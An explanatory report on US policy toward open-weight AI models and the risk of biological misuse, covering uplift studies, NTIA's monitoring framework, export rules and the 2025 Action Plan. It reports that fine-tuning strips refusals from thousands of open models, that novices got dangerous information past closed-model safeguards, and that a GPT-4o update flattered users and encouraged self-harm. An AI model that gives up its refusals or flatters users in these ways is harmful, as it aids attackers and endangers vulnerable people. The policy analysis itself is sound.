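# Open-weight AI models and biological misuse in US policy, 2025 and after

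## What open-weight release is and why biological misuse matters to it

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone may download. The weights are numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns a question into an answer. Anyone with a copy can run the model and change it. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and people reach it only through an app or a programming interface that the developer controls. From 2025 the US government encouraged developers to publish weights, while also warning that advanced AI might help people make biological weapons. How far these two positions conflict depends on what a developer gives up by publishing weights and how much a model adds to what an attacker can already do.

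### Weights, licenses and fine-tuning

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international panel of experts, places releases on a scale from models that nobody outside the company can use to models whose weights, training data and code are all public and free of restrictions. Most models called "open source" are not fully open. Meta's Llama models, for instance, come with weights but no training code, and under a restrictive license. Such a license does little to prevent misuse. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers struggle to enforce the terms and that malicious users can easily ignore them.

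Some open-weight models run on a personal device, while others need specialized hardware. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) writes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. Hedlin also cites an estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that in July 2026 the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. If the lag in biology is similar, open-weight models will fairly soon be able to do what closed models can do now.

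Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, and it can add abilities or remove refusals. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, and Perplexity, an American search company, fine-tuned the model to stop following Chinese Communist Party censorship. Perplexity needed nothing from DeepSeek beyond the released weights. It named the new model *R1 1776*, tested it on more than 1,000 examples in several languages using human and automated judges, and found that it did as well as the original on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks.

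The same kind of training can also remove a model's refusal to discuss dangerous pathogens, because nothing in the technique is specific to censorship. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

### What the developer gives up and what users gain

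Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help. Developers train models to refuse certain requests and filter the questions and answers that pass through a hosted service, and some remove hazardous material from the training data. Once the weights are published, a person running the model on their own machine can leave out the filters, because they are separate programs. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but fine-tuning can reverse them.

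Safeguards are harder to remove when a model never learned the harmful material. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites work in which removing harmful examples from the training data prevented adversarial fine-tuning ten times more effectively than adding defenses after training, though it may also weaken useful abilities. Casper and colleagues are more cautious, noting that results so far vary with how developers filter the data and that filtering seems to work better on a whole scientific domain than on a niche topic. They also hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so developers can aim only to make removal laborious.

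A developer that hosts its own model can also watch how people use it, check who they are and ban accounts that break the rules. Once the weights are public, the developer can do none of this by default. Kapoor and colleagues note, though, that many people run open models on commercial hosting platforms, and a developer might arrange some monitoring with those hosts. That monitoring would not cover anyone who runs the model locally.

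Finally, a developer cannot recall a model after releasing its weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with more than 3 million downloads a month, which OpenAI could not roll back in this way. Sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users but not a motivated person who already has a copy or can find one elsewhere.

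The control that closed developers keep is imperfect too. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little biological training access to several AI models, including the closed models o3 from OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google. Despite the safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information with dangerous uses. Both models came out before their developers introduced heavier biological safeguards later in 2025, so the figure probably overstates how easy it is to get such information from a leading closed service today. Still, a developer that publishes weights gives up only partial control, and the larger part of that loss is the ability to fix failures in the safeguards after finding them.

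These losses come with considerable gains for everyone else. A hospital or a bank can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending confidential records to another company. Open-weight models are often cheaper, as Hedlin notes, and firms can adapt them to narrow tasks. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but groups that could never afford this can fine-tune a published model for a minority language or medical note-taking.

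Researchers benefit most directly from open release. Studies of a model's inner workings need the weights, and some experiments need a model without filters. Scientists who want to repeat an experiment need the model to stay available, and companies regularly retire closed models. Released weights cannot be recalled, which is the main objection to open release, but it also means researchers can keep using the same model. Kapoor and colleagues note that several kinds of research need more than the weights. Tracing a model's biases to their source, for example, also requires the training data.

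### Why biology is the usual test case

A pathogen that spreads from person to person multiplies after its release, so a very small group could in principle cause harm on a scale that otherwise takes a state. This risk is especially concerning for open-weight models because nobody can recall them once they are published. Society can observe how people use a published model for fraud or spam and adjust, but a single successful biological attack might cause unacceptable harm before society could do so.

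Biological knowledge that could help someone build a weapon is also used in medicine. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* lists reasoning over biological data, predicting chemical reactions and guiding laboratory experiments as abilities that drive scientific progress and could also help someone build a weapon. A developer that removes biology from a model therefore makes it less useful to vaccine researchers too. The overlap also complicates testing. An experiment on whether AI helps people make weapons could itself break the law or a treaty, so researchers mostly measure performance on harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones.

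Evaluators try to measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than with the other means they already have, usually the internet. Test scores alone do not show uplift. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, reports that the leading model scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of specialized questions about laboratory troubleshooting, while expert virologists answering in their own fields scored 22.1%. But a model can answer such questions well and still be of little use to someone with no laboratory experience. That person lacks what biologists call tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing the work and find hard to write down.

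*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on this point, conducted in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. The study randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models, with the developers' safety filters off. Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants attempted harmless tasks that together resemble the production of a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So few people finished in either group that the trial could not have detected a moderate effect. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible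 range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed.

The results are very different for biology problems that people can solve on a computer. The study by Zhang and colleagues covered eight sets of these problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert score. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that participants were not getting all the help the models could have given.

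Two pieces from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risk, dispute the obvious reading of the two results, that AI supplies knowledge but practical skill remains the obstacle. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) worked with researchers at RAND to re-examine the chat transcripts and notebooks from the laboratory trial. They found that the models had often given wrong advice on a step that required only computation, and that many participants then carried the mistake into the laboratory. Among those who worked from a sound plan, the success rate at the practical stage of that task may have been as high as 41%. Models from 2026 no longer make the same errors. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the term "tacit knowledge" covers skills that differ greatly in difficulty. A beginner can learn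 basic manual techniques in days under supervision or in weeks alone, while learning to diagnose a failure that no manual describes takes years. In their view, the simplest routes to misuse require only the basic skills.

The reanalysis concludes only that a repeat of the trial with current models could find large uplift, not that it would. The reassuring 2025 result therefore applies to the models of that year and may not hold for current ones. The need for laboratory skill is a real barrier, but nobody has measured well how much it hinders misuse.

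### Novices, experts and two kinds of model

Uplift depends on the user's expertise. Novices mainly lack knowledge and practice, so a model that helps them increases the number of people who could attempt an attack. Experts already have the knowledge, but a model may help them work faster or design something that goes beyond known pathogens. Specialists still disagree about which effect matters more, and researchers can learn little about one group by testing the other.

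OpenAI's main threshold in biology is High capability, which *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes as the ability to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches this threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks.

Most of this evidence concerns language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots. Biological models are a separate class, trained on DNA, RNA or protein data instead of ordinary text. They predict how a molecule behaves or propose a new one rather than coach a beginner through a procedure, which until recently made them tools for specialists. One such model has generated a substantially modified virus, though of a type that infects only bacteria. Open release is already normal for these models.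 The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey that rated 23% of the highest-performing biological tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. A separate survey, of 375 tools, found that only 3% had any safeguards. The separation between the two classes is also weakening, because language models can now operate biological tools for users who could not run them unaided.

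### Marginal and absolute risk

Once a developer has some estimate of uplift, it must decide what to compare that estimate with. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what existing models and other sources already make possible. Absolute risk is the risk a model poses regardless of what else is available.

Marginal risk and absolute risk can lead to opposite conclusions about the same release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice using only the internet has a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing some dangerous project, and that open-weight models already in circulation raise the chance to 10 in 1,000. A developer now wants to publish another model that also gives a 10 in 1,000 chance. The new model's marginal risk is zero because the same help is already available. Its absolute risk is still a tenfold increase over the internet alone, and someone who finds that risk unacceptable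 will say that nobody should publish such a model.

The practical argument for the marginal view is that withholding the new model would protect no one while denying its benefits to hospitals, firms and researchers. The argument for the absolute view is that the existing danger may already be too high, and that "no worse than the last one" sets no upper limit, since small increases can add up over many releases. The first *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) described a high-level consensus that marginal risk was the right measure for openness. The 2026 edition calls marginal risk "one approach" and stresses that it is complex in practice.

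Part of the difficulty is choosing the comparison. Kapoor and colleagues count closed models among the existing alternatives. But a developer can monitor a closed model and cut off access to it, which is not possible with a downloaded one, so help from a closed model is not available in the same sense. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with both open and closed models in its worst-case tests of August 2025. A newer trial, described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), used a single open-weight rival. The developer, Reflection, had novices spend five hours planning the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, on paper only, with either its Beam model or the Chinese model Kimi K3. This design can show whether Beam helps more than Kimi K3 does, but not whether both help too much, because no group worked without AI.

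Even such limited comparisons are uncommon. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues found that existing research was insufficient to characterize the marginal risk of open models for bioweapons. In November 2026 the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* still found that most evaluations do not systematically compare models with what is already available.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does most of the US government's measurement of AI models. By November 2026, NIST's page for the center was headed *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The new name follows the Trump administration's campaign to replace the term "AI", which *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes.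 The center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of American and foreign models, concentrating on demonstrable risks in areas such as cyberattacks, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

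## From monitoring open models to promoting them, 2023 to July 2025

Between October 2023 and January 2025 the Biden administration developed a policy of leaving open weights unrestricted for the time being, watching for signs of danger and being ready to act. The Trump administration abandoned the main legal instruments within four months of taking office and moved toward promoting open models. Biden's officials had already made some of the arguments that the Trump administration used.

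### The executive order of October 2023

*Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, defined a category of AI called the dual-use foundation model. Such a model is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, weights) and works in many contexts. It also performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. The order's first example is "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The other examples are powerful cyberattacks and the evasion of human control.

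The words about easy modification matter a great deal for open weights, as does a sentence after the definition, under which a model qualifies even if its developer has added safeguards against dangerous uses. A model that refuses every question about pathogens would therefore count as dual-use if a little fine-tuning could make it capable of helping an attacker. The definition covers what an attacker could turn the model into as well as what the developer released, and OpenAI's worst-case tests of August 2025 rest on the same idea.

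The order allowed companies to release models in this category, but it told the Commerce Department to require them to disclose their training plans, who held the weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of safety tests. Until NIST wrote guidance on testing, companies had to include the results of any tests of whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons.

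The order also set provisional reporting thresholds based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The general threshold was 10²⁶ operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, it was 10²³, a thousand times lower, presumably because officials thought these models could be dangerous at a much smaller scale.

Reporting on how a company guards its weights makes little sense when the company intends to publish them. The order dealt with open weights separately and gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report to the president. It acknowledged "substantial benefits to innovation" from open weights and substantial security risks, such as the removal of safeguards. The report was to cover voluntary, regulatory and international ways of managing these risks and benefits. The order also required the Department of Homeland Security to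 identify the types of model that might present CBRN risks and recommend how to oversee their training, publication and use.

### What the Commerce Department's study found on biology

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, conducted the study. In the department's announcement of the consultation, NTIA head Alan Davidson said that the accessibility of open models "also poses serious risks". NTIA received 332 comments and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July 2024.

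The study describes two ways open weights could add to the danger from CBRN weapons. More people could access the model, including people unable to build one or bypass a closed model's safeguards. Modified copies could also spread, along with instructions for misusing them, without the developer's knowledge. But NTIA concluded that no model then available, open or closed, helped more with these tasks than information already on the internet. It added that designing a weapon may not be the hardest part, because physically producing the agent also takes expertise and equipment.

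The reassurance applied only to the models of mid-2024. NTIA expected that future models might pose a risk if they were trained on confidential or carefully selected CBRN data, or if they became much better at multi-step reasoning. DeepSeek R1, released about six months after the study, was built specifically for multi-step reasoning. That does not show that R1 gave anyone biological uplift, but it was the kind of change NTIA had said could make its finding out of date.

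The study also covers biological design tools, its term for biological models. Many were too small to meet the executive order's definition, and some had only hundreds of millions of parameters. NTIA still wanted officials to consider sufficiently capable tools of any size alongside the larger models.

NTIA judged all of this by marginal risk, and its version of the test is stricter than the usual one. A risk counts only if it meets three conditions:

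1. It is greater with open weights than with closed models.
2. It is greater than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, or from smaller AI models.
3. It comes from future releases and goes beyond what already published weights make possible.

The third condition exists because a restriction works best on unpublished models. But NTIA rejected the conclusion that a developer may publish an unsafe model whenever an equally unsafe one is already available. In its view, the government should manage the risks of both.

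The study acknowledges that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction under this test might appear only after a dangerous model had been developed or published, which could be too late for an open model. Researchers mostly study models that are already out, and their results give little information about the next release.

### Collect, evaluate, act

NTIA considered three policies: restricting open weights, monitoring them, and accepting or promoting openness. It advised against restrictions "at this time" because the evidence was not enough to show that they were needed or to rule out needing them later. Restrictions would slow research and might push investment and talent abroad. Some commenters also argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights as it protects some open-source software.

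NTIA was just as wary of simply promoting openness, because it thought this would limit the government's ability to understand the risks as they developed. If a model created a new biological threat, anyone "from foreign nations to amateur technologists" could use it. NTIA therefore chose monitoring, which it divided into three steps.

In the first step of NTIA's plan, the government would collect evidence by auditing models, funding research and listing specific risks, each with measurable indicators and a threshold. Closed models are especially useful to study because open models tend to reach the same abilities months or years later. NTIA also wanted the government to decide which models should be tested before anyone published their weights.

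In the second step, officials compare the indicators with the thresholds. They also estimate what NTIA calls the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and an open one matching it. If the runway is a year, officials have a year to study the closed model and decide whether to let the ability spread.

The third step is to act once the marginal risks "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefits. The government might stop a model's distribution altogether, allow only hosted access, or give the weights only to approved users. It might instead control something other than the model, such as the physical materials needed for a weapon.

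An appendix works through an example in which AI helps someone make a weapon. Its two indicators are how much training a person still needs with the model and how hard the materials are to obtain. The table lists the options for each combination. "Weights" means restricting open weights and access to closed models of a particular class, "materials" means restricting specific materials, and "fine-tuning" means security controls on customizing closed models with sensitive data.

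| Source of materials | Average person | Hobbyist or bachelor's degree | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local store or internet search | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialty supplier, no legal restrictions | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights or materials | Materials |
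| Specialty supplier, light legal burden | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights or materials | Do nothing |
| Specialty supplier, heavily regulated | Weights | Weights | Do nothing | Do nothing |

The grid lists restricting weights as an option in every case where the model enables an average person or a hobbyist, and in none where the user still needs a doctorate. Where the law already regulates the materials heavily, it is the only option listed for average people and hobbyists. Read as a rule, the grid would limit open release when a model lets people without advanced training make a weapon. That is close to a limiting principle, a stated test for when a model should not be released openly.

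However, NTIA did not adopt it as one. The appendix illustrates how officials might decide and leaves the actual thresholds to specialists. It also measures what a person can do with the model, which the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues later showed is very hard to establish. The study conceded that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks.

Despite the study's caveats, the administration presented it as an endorsement of open models. NTIA (2024) announced it under the title *NTIA Supports Open Models to Promote AI Innovation*.

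### The AI Diffusion Rule and the best open model

A week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first federal export control on model weights as part of the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It took effect on January 13, 2025, and companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it. Much of the rule concerned exports of advanced chips. The control on weights covered only "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models".

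BIS justified the rule partly by the risk of biological weapons. It gave the example of a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences, which could let non-experts design and produce weapons at low cost by supplying protocols and helping them fix problems. This reasoning applies at least as strongly to open-weight models, which users can run without supervision, but the rule did not restrict them.

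According to the law firm WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), the control covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, counting later training such as fine-tuning. Exporting a covered model's weights to any country required a license, and BIS would presume denial for most countries. An exception let companies based in the United States and certain allied countries receive weights without a license, subject to conditions. BIS believed that no existing model met the criteria.

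Published weights were exempt. Export law generally treats information as published when the public can obtain it without restrictions on passing it on. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the website LessWrong, takes the exemption to cover every open-weight model, including Meta's Llama. But the law firm WilmerHale says the exemption depends on the terms of the license. Llama's license is restrictive, so Llama might not have been exempt.

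The exemption was deliberate. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes BIS as finding that the economic and social benefits of publishing open weights "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models". The word "currently" implies that the balance could change, but the quoted passage does not include a level of risk at which it would.

Open models also determined which closed models needed a license. A closed model was exempt if it was less powerful than the most powerful published model. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, explains that this applied even to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Power was measured by the number of operations used in training, so the threshold for closed models was in effect 10²⁶ operations or the number used to train the most powerful published model, whichever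 was larger.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the largest open model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. A closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would need no license, while one trained with 4 × 10²⁶ would. If another developer then published a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶, neither closed model would need a license. According to WilmerHale, a closed model built on published weights was also exempt if the extra training stayed below a ceiling.

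This is marginal-risk reasoning, because it makes little sense to guard a closed model when foreign buyers can download a stronger one. But the rule did not apply any test to publishing the stronger model, even though that publication changed which closed models were controlled. A company that needed a license to send its weights to one foreign customer could have posted them online for everyone without a license. The rule's threshold was the amount of computation used in training, which is at best a rough guide to what a model can do and does not measure biological ability.

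DeepSeek exposed the weakness of that measure almost at once, since its models evidently came close to the frontier while staying well below the rule's threshold. The company reported training V3, the model behind R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text) with 37 billion parameters active for each. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold.

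### How the instruments ended

President Trump rescinded Biden's order through Executive Order 14148 on January 20, 2025, his first day in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model therefore no longer triggered federal reporting. NTIA's study had no legal force of its own, and the order that called for it was rescinded less than six months after the study was published, before the cycle it proposed was in operation. Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made American dominance in AI the stated policy and called for an action plan within 180 days, but contained no new test for open weights.

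On May 13, two days before companies had to comply with the Diffusion Rule, BIS began to rescind it. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) reports that BIS said it would not enforce the rule and would issue a replacement "in the future". BIS had not yet issued a formal notice of rescission, and Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* notes that the agency gave neither a timeline nor the intended content of a replacement.

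The administration had not replaced the rule when it published its AI Action Plan in July. Losing the rule had little practical effect on open-weight models, because it had exempted them. Losing the monitoring that NTIA had recommended mattered more, because it was the only part of the earlier policy designed to find out when an exemption had become unsafe.

### DeepSeek and the new administration

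DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump took office. It performed nearly as well as leading American reasoning models and had a permissive license. On January 27 the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry and said that cheaper methods could be a good thing.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist whom Trump had put in charge of AI policy at the White House, wrote on X that R1 showed how competitive the AI race would be, and that Trump had been right to rescind Biden's order because it had burdened American companies without binding China. He also told Fox News that there was substantial evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If so, R1 got part of its ability from a closed model, and keeping weights private had not fully protected OpenAI's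 lead.

R1 also left NTIA less time to make policy. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on policy for open-weight models, cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models trailed the best closed ones by about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. It reports that DeepSeek then narrowed the gap, although Meta's Llama 4 fell short of expectations. A shorter gap gives officials less time to test a closed model before an open one can do the same things. The leading open developer was now also Chinese, and a US rule on publication would not bind it. NTIA had listed a related objection to restrictions, that US action would not remove the risk if other countries did not restrict their models.

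Some politicians wanted to respond with restrictions. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a bill to ban importing AI technology from China or exporting it there. Critics read the bill as broad enough to cover downloading or publishing weights. Congress did not pass the bill.

The administration took a different direction at the AI Action Summit in Paris on February 11, where Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. He warned that heavy regulation could kill the industry and suggested that large companies asking for safety rules might be protecting their own position. The United States declined to sign the summit's declaration. Vance spoke about regulation in general and offered no criteria for judging open-weight releases, but a government that distrusted safety rules as a tool of incumbents was unlikely to restrict releases that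 help their smaller rivals.

### Two arguments for American open models

Officials and companies gave two reasons for wanting the world to use American open models. The two reasons often appeared together but depend on different facts.

The competitive argument is about market share and influence. If good American models are free to download, foreign developers build on them instead of on Chinese ones, and their software and habits form around American models. NTIA had made this argument in 2024, when it expected open American models to discourage other countries from building their own, give the United States more say over global norms and draw developing countries away from rivals' models. After R1, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that there would be a global open-source standard and that it was important that the standard be American.

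NTIA also noted that rivals can download American weights, use them for military and intelligence work, and avoid some of the burden that US chip controls are meant to impose. The competitive argument is a reason to publish weights, but it does not settle how much risk is too much when a model has dangerous biological abilities, because a release that wins foreign users also reaches attackers.

The values argument concerns the content of models' output and the political assumptions it reflects. NTIA thought that systems built on American weights might be more likely to uphold democratic values, though it cautioned that this was "not a given". Vance applied the argument to domestic politics as a senator in March 2024, calling open source the solution to left-wing bias in AI. In Paris, he promised that American AI would be free from ideological bias and would not become a tool for authoritarian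 censorship.

This argument is the weaker of the two on technical grounds, because a foreign government could retrain an American model to suit itself as freely as Perplexity retrained R1. It is stronger for users who never modify a model, since they get whatever the developer trained into it. But they also keep the model's trained refusals, so they are not the main concern for biological misuse.

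### What the companies asked for

In February the White House invited public comments on its coming action plan and received more than 10,000. Three of the developers that responded had different interests in open weights.

Meta argued that open models were essential to American leadership over China. In its March 13 comment, OpenAI described DeepSeek as state-subsidized and state-controlled, and urged the government to promote the export of "democratic AI". OpenAI still kept its leading models closed, but Sam Altman, its chief executive, had said after R1's release that the company had been on the wrong side of history on open source. On March 31, OpenAI announced that it would release an open-weight language model. Altman promised extra testing because users could modify the model after its release.

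Anthropic, which develops the closed Claude models, gave the most attention to biology. In its March 6 comment, it reported that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had made worrying progress on abilities relevant to biological weapons. In the company's own tests, DeepSeek R1 had answered most questions about biological weaponization even when the malicious intent was obvious. Anthropic had a commercial interest in drawing attention to a rival's failings. The tests also measured whether R1 would answer, not how much uplift its answers provided.

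Anthropic asked the government to build the capacity to test any powerful model, foreign or domestic, for national security risks. It also made recommendations on chip export controls, security at AI laboratories, energy, government use of AI and AI's economic effects, but did not recommend a rule on when to withhold weights. NTIA had expected the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute to test leading models before and after release. In June the department renamed the institute CAISI. The center published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models that September, two months after the Action Plan made promoting open models federal policy.

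## The July 2025 AI Action Plan on open models and on biological weapons

On July 23, 2025, the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, a set of recommendations to federal agencies. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* page lists them under three "pillars": accelerating innovation, building infrastructure, and leading in international diplomacy and security. Support for open-weight models appears near the start of the first pillar, and biological weapons are covered at the end of the third.

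Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst who spent five months in the White House, was the plan's main staff writer. He explained his thinking in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that produces a podcast, and looked back on the plan in June 2026 in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. A staff writer does not speak for an administration, but the interviews are useful evidence of what the drafters were thinking. According to Ball, the plan covered only what the executive branch could do without new laws, which explains some but not all of its omissions.

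### The case for open models

AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces the plan's full text. The passage on open models begins with three practical reasons for supporting them. Startups can adapt an open model without depending on a closed provider. Many businesses and governments hold sensitive data that they cannot send to an outside company. Academic researchers often need a model's weights and training data to run rigorous experiments.

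The Action Plan also cites competition with other countries. It says that America needs leading open models "founded on American values", and that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in some areas of business and research. Officials and companies had been making both arguments since DeepSeek released R1, and the plan made them federal policy. Ball had another reason, which is not in the plan. He told 80,000 Hours that he entered AI policy to defend open source because he feared that a few AI companies would gain too much power. In public he had mostly made arguments about innovation and adoption, because those made sense to people at the time.

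The AI Action Plan states that whether to release a model openly is "fundamentally up to the developer" and that the government should create a supportive environment. The word "fundamentally" may leave room for exceptions, but the passage lists none.

Five actions follow:

- Agencies should help develop a financial market for computing power, so that startups and academics can buy it without long contracts.
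- They should work with technology companies to give researchers more computing, models and data through the National AI Research Resource, a pilot program.
- They should prepare that program for permanent operation.
- The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) should lead a new national research plan for AI.
- NTIA should bring companies and others together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models.

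None of these actions concerns misuse. The research plan comes closest, because another passage calls for it to prioritize interpretability, control and robustness. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* also notes that the research plan's 2023 edition had a section on safety. But research priorities do not affect whether a particular model is released. NTIA's task shows how much policy had changed. A year earlier, the agency had advised the government to monitor open weights for signs of danger, but in this passage its only task is to promote their use.

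### CBRNE weapons and synthetic DNA

Near its end, the plan warns that the most powerful AI systems may soon pose new national security risks, such as cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive (CBRNE) weapons. The plan says that because America leads in AI, the risks in American models are a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon have. CAISI is to evaluate frontier systems "in partnership with frontier AI developers" and with agencies that have relevant expertise. It is also to examine adversaries' models for backdoors and other malicious behavior. Federal agencies are to recruit leading AI researchers.

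The plan's next and last passage covers biosecurity. It predicts that AI will bring new cures but "could create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens", and it proposes screening for those actors. Laboratories commonly order synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers or make it on benchtop machines. To screen an order, a supplier checks whether it contains a dangerous sequence and whether the customer is legitimate. The plan would require every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers and equipment with such checks. OSTP would also arrange for suppliers to share data about suspicious customers, which matters because a buyer can divide an order among several companies. Hopkins points out that a supplier cannot know whether one fragment could be combined with fragments ordered elsewhere.

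| Passage | Reason | Action | Responsible body | Consequence in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Innovation, sensitive data, research, geostrategic value, American values | Widen access to computing and promote adoption | NIST, OSTP, the National Science Foundation and NTIA | None for a dangerous model |
| Frontier risks | Possible new cyber and CBRNE risks | Evaluate frontier models with their developers | CAISI, with expert agencies | None |
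| Biosecurity: DNA orders | AI could help malicious actors make pathogens | Make federally funded institutions use suppliers that screen | None named | Enforcement, of a kind still to be decided |
| Biosecurity: customer data | Same | Help suppliers share data on suspicious customers | OSTP | None |
| Biosecurity: models | Same | Build and update AI evaluations | CAISI, security agencies and research institutions | None |

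In the three passages, enforcement applies only to laboratories that buy DNA. The Action Plan calls for "enforcement mechanisms" there rather than relying on a laboratory's own word. AI developers face no equivalent requirement, even for a model that CAISI finds dangerous.

### What does not connect

The two security passages contain the same instruction, word for word, to build and update national security evaluations, but neither mentions open weights. The open-weight passage does not mention security, CAISI, or any risk from open models.

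The plan also attaches no consequence to a bad evaluation result. It sets no score or level of uplift at which anyone must act, and it does not require CAISI to publish its findings on CBRNE weapons. It does tell CAISI to publish, "as appropriate", evaluations of Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. It also suggests that regulators might eventually use evaluations when applying existing law to AI, but the federal government had no rule on publishing model weights for them to apply.

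The plan's most serious omission for open models is that it does not ask for evaluation before release. Suppose CAISI finds in December that a model released in July gives novices serious help with a pathogen. The developer of a closed model can then add a filter or withdraw it. If the weights are public, CAISI can still use the finding to warn vaccine makers and DNA suppliers and to influence the next release, but no one can recall the copies already downloaded.

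The Action Plan also does not state which version of a model CAISI should test. Biden's rescinded order counted a model as dangerous if someone could easily modify it to be dangerous. Under the Action Plan, an evaluator could test a model with its refusals in place and report reassuring results, even though users could remove those refusals the same week.

The plan comes closest to limiting open models in another part of its first pillar, "Protect Commercial and Government AI Innovations", which calls for officials and companies to weigh the spread of the most advanced AI against "national security concerns". That sentence could support a rule on open release. But the only action listed under it is to help American developers guard against hackers, insiders and similar threats. This would protect a company's secrets, which no longer include its weights once it publishes them.

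### How people received the plan

Early coverage treated the open-weight passage as good news for open source. FedScoop, which covers federal technology, called it a strong endorsement, and the Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source* highlighted the dedicated section. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) described the support as unexpected, because some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge the United States shared. That security objection to open release concerns a rival state catching up and does not address the risk of a small group making a weapon.

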